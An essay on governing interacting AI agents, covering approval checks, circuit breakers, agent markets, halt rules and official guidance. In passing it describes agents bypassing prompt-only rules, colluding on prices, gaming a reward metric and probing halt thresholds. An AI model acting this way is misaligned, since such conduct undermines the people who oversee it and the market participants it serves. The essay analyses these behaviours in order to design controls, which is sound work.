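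The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends building human approval into the software around the agent where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. It also advises companies to monitor how often approvers overrule an agent and how fast they respond. This can help identify approvers who are probably not reading the requests, such as someone who accepts 500 in a row at two seconds each.

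The framework includes the example of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent deals with 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

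A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic actions every two weeks, so a fault could go unnoticed for at least that long. Dayos also counts password resets as fully reversible, which seems too generous. A company can reset a password again, but it can't take back data that an impostor copied in the meantime. The same problem affects many actions that other agents can see, because those agents may act on the result before anyone undoes it.

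A deployer can also use different models for agents that check each other's work, though models from different suppliers still share many errors. The most reliable limit is to decline a connection. The deployer then gives up whatever the connection would have earned, so declining makes most sense when the other side won't name an owner or agree on how to cancel an order.

### Delays, totals and automatic holds

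A platform can slow a feedback loop without knowing what causes it. If Amazon had accepted price changes only once an hour, the fly-book spiral would have taken at least two days to pass $23 million, however fast the sellers' programs ran. The loop would still exist, and honest sellers would have to accept hour-old prices. A delay is therefore useful only if someone checks for trouble in the meantime.

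*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three layers of checks for markets where agents trade. In the first layer, software watches transactions and flags suspicious ones. In the second, another automated system can freeze a transaction or an account while it gathers evidence. In the third, people decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

The middle layer reduces the number of false alarms that people have to review. In a market with a million transactions a day, 10 of them harmful, a first layer that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of its flags would be wrong. If the second layer dismisses 95% of the false alarms, people would receive about 60 cases a day, which a small team can handle. But the platform may still have delayed about 1,000 honest deals in the process.

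Checks on single transactions miss harm that appears only in the total, such as sellers' agents together reserving far too much stock, so the platform also has to track totals.

### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a threshold. US stock markets have had one for the whole market since the 1980s. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) gives the current thresholds. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, though not after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

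China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe the result in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the main index was down 5% by 1:12 pm and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Less than 7 minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the second halt came about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

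One explanation is the *magnet effect*, which Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994. Someone who needs to sell shares today would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. But if the index is down 4.8% and trading halts at 5%, that person may soon be unable to sell, and so has reason to sell immediately. When many people do this, their sales cause the halt they were trying to avoid.

The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, while the general price trend and volatility did not change. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of waiting orders did not. The pattern was absent in a comparison period when the index also moved sharply but no circuit breakers were in place. However, the Chinese rule lasted only four trading days and halted trading on two of them. Another study of the same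 episode, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's data support this, whereas volatility was stable in the Chinese study. According to MIT Sloan, the model also shows that circuit breakers generally lower prices. The paper concludes that they can leave investors better or worse off overall.

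This research suggests setting the thresholds for halts far apart. On 4 January, the Chinese index fell two percentage points in about six minutes of trading. At that speed, falling the six points between the first two American thresholds would have taken about 18 minutes. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds, in a model, that triggering halts on volatility instead of price reduces the side effects.

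Agents could rush to act before a halt, as traders do, and so trigger it. Suppose a platform pauses all new jobs when agents have reserved 900 of its 1,000 units of computing power. Reservations stand at 850, and 100 agents know the rule. If each reserves one extra unit in case of a pause, the total reaches 950 and the pause begins, though nobody needed the extra units. Keeping the exact threshold secret, as Reid and colleagues recommend, makes it harder to act just before the halt. Agents that have been through several halts may still learn roughly where the threshold is.

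Halting agents is also harder than halting share trading. An investor whose order has not gone through still has the same shares and money, but an agent stopped partway through a task may have paid for a flight without booking the hotel, or moved only half of a company's files. A sensible halt would block new tasks immediately but let agents complete or undo their current step, unless that step is part of the problem.

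### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked markets where agents trade. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they arose by accident, and by *permeability*, meaning how much events inside and outside the economy affect each other. They expect a large, permeable one to emerge by accident unless people intervene. In such an economy, a crash among agents could quickly spread to everyone else.

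One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. If people hold $10 million in agent credits and the exchange converts at most 1% a day, no more than $100,000 can move into other markets on the first day of a panic. The limit protects outsiders, but people who hold credits could still lose nearly everything. The limit could also produce a magnet effect, as holders hurry to convert before the day's allowance runs out. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

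They also propose auctions to share out scarce resources such as computing power or data access, an idea that comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency, and the result is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency than their own (the *envy test*).

In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday room, and one gives way in return for payment. Suppose each agent has 100 credits, and the room is worth 60 credits to Anna and 40 to Ben. Anna takes the room and pays Ben *p* credits.

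- Anna does not envy Ben if 60 + (100 − *p*) ≥ 100 + *p*, so *p* can be at most 30.
- Ben does not envy Anna if 100 + *p* ≥ 40 + (100 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 20.

Any payment from 20 to 30 credits passes the envy test, so the test would not detect a stronger agent that consistently got the better end of that range. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better even when everyone starts with the same budget. They add that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, so it would need other measures alongside it.

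A *mission economy* would pay agents for progress towards a shared goal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest early trials such as running a university's energy grid and allocating water in a farming district. The usual difficulty is that agents may improve the measure without achieving the goal. For example, if a campus rewards lower meter readings, an agent can move equipment to a building without a meter. Tomašev and colleagues list several criticisms of such missions among people, including unintended harm to other goals, and concede that the missions have yet to succeed in many areas. They present no experiment with any of these markets and recommend limited trials first.

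### The incentive to leave

A market with safety restrictions must also keep firms from leaving. Suppose the restrictions cost each of its 100 firms $1,000 a month in delays and fees. A firm that moves to an unrestricted market saves that amount, but its faster trading adds $5,000 a month to the expected losses from crashes. All 100 firms share those losses equally, so the departing firm bears only $50 of them and gains $950. If every firm leaves for the same reason, each saves $1,000 but bears 100 × $50 = $5,000 in added expected losses, which leaves it $4,000 a month worse off.

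Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate the same incentive with a hundred fishing boats in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten keep fishing and bring back the only catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved agents could lose out in the same way, since agents have no equivalent of the fines and reputations that restrain captains. Marketplaces can already expel an agent, so this claim is too strong for them, but it describes the open web fairly well.

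Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls permeability, so changing it requires many parties to act together. They also expect agents to negotiate faster and faster, because speed may win better deals. That would increase the disadvantage of staying in a slow market.

One proposed remedy is a law against dealing with unregistered agents. In the example above, a fine deters a firm if the fine multiplied by the monthly chance of getting caught exceeds $950. If inspectors catch 5% of offenders each month, the fine must exceed $19,000. Payment companies could help by refusing to serve unregistered agents, though firms might then switch to cryptocurrency.

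The market can instead make staying worthwhile. If buyers trust registered agents enough to bring each firm more than $950 a month in extra profit, no fine is necessary. This advantage is fragile, because buyers will leave if enough sellers do. This approach will probably work best on a platform that is already large.

### One authority, many platforms or separate powers

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people escape constant conflict by giving up some freedoms to a single sovereign. Bariach and Law, like Baronchelli, use Hobbes to think about agents. A single authority could stop agents anywhere, and firms couldn't escape its rules by moving. But it would need the agreement of rival governments, and one bad rule or corrupt official would affect every market.

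If each platform sets its own rules, decisions can be fast and made by people who have the data. This works less well for problems that span platforms. For example, sellers' agents on two marketplaces might copy each other's prices and push them up. Either marketplace could break the loop by freezing prices, but the first to do so may lose sales to the other, so both may wait. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale also benefits from higher prices.

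Baronchelli's alternative is to give different powers to separate institutions. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça favour a similar polycentric approach, with several centres of authority, in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they argue that agents are difficult to govern because they are both actors and institutions. Stock markets offer an example of divided authority. After the Flash Crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled extreme trades, regulators investigated and changed the rules, and prosecutors later charged a trader.

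Separate bodies still need a rule for who can stop the agents. Suppose three bodies monitor a market and their errors are independent. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a real emergency in time and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on an ordinary day.

| Who must agree to a halt | Real emergencies stopped | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 99% | 11 a year |
| Any two bodies | 90% | One in about 9 years |
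| All three bodies | 51% | One in about 2,700 years |

Requiring two bodies to agree looks like a good compromise if halts are very disruptive. If halts cause little disruption, letting any one body order them is better. The calculation overstates how well all three options would work, because bodies that use the same monitoring software would miss the same emergencies. It also assumes that the bodies have time to consult each other. For problems that develop in seconds, they would have to agree on a rule beforehand and let software apply it.

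Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to outlaw large groups of agents. Davenport argues that people must monitor agents themselves and can supervise perhaps fewer than ten. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Davenport quotes, agree that ease of monitoring is critical but expect agents to monitor each other. They admit that nobody has worked out how to do this.

Davenport is right that nobody can follow thousands of agents, but a limit on the total actions that agents can take without review would address this concern more directly than a limit on their number. A limit on number would miss dangerous cases. Nine agents that each take 10 actions a second take 5,400 a minute, which is far too many to check, and two sellers are enough for collusion or a price spiral. It would also ban useful cases, and would have prevented the run of 10,000 agents that solved the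 Navier–Stokes problem. Defining a group would be hard too. OpenAI meant its agents in July to work separately, and a marketplace can bring together 500 buyers who have only one agent each.

### What official texts require

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it has no separate rules for groups of agents. Its strictest duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors, including errors from interaction with other systems, and a person must be able to interrupt them. These duties do not specifically require companies to test their agents together, and many ordinary purchasing agents probably fall outside them. Most of the duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

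The Act's transparency rules started to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule protects people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to another agent. The Act also has rules on reporting serious incidents, which it defines mainly by harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A price spiral that only cost people money would probably not count.

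Singapore's framework is voluntary. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version covers interacting agents more directly than the EU Act does. It warns about agents that misunderstand each other, work against each other or collude, and about companies that lose track of how many agents they have. IMDA adds that outcomes are harder to test for when agents work across organisations, especially if a company cannot inspect the other organisation's systems.

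On 1 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as their first on the subject. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems (*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). Common practice is much looser, judging by VentureBeat's surveys on automated changes to live systems.

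The guidance is also voluntary, but it may have legal effects. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risks and to expect growing pressure to comply. In a negligence case, a claimant could cite such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Much of what the public knows about incidents still depends on what companies choose to disclose. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, notes that OpenAI has identified six incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. Davenport complains that the company was very slow to report such cases. Azhar also recalls the Morris worm of 1988, which infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet and led to a dedicated emergency response team. Governments could set up a similar body for agents and require companies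 to send it reports in a common format. They could also require rival firms to submit their agents for joint tests, with legal protection for the results so that firms aren't sued for participating honestly.

A duty to report only completed attacks would have helped little in July, because OpenAI discovered its agents' role only afterwards. The useful warnings were the earlier message boards and the June security alert, so a reporting rule would have to cover near misses like these. American aviation has had a working model since 1976. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and those who do get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations.
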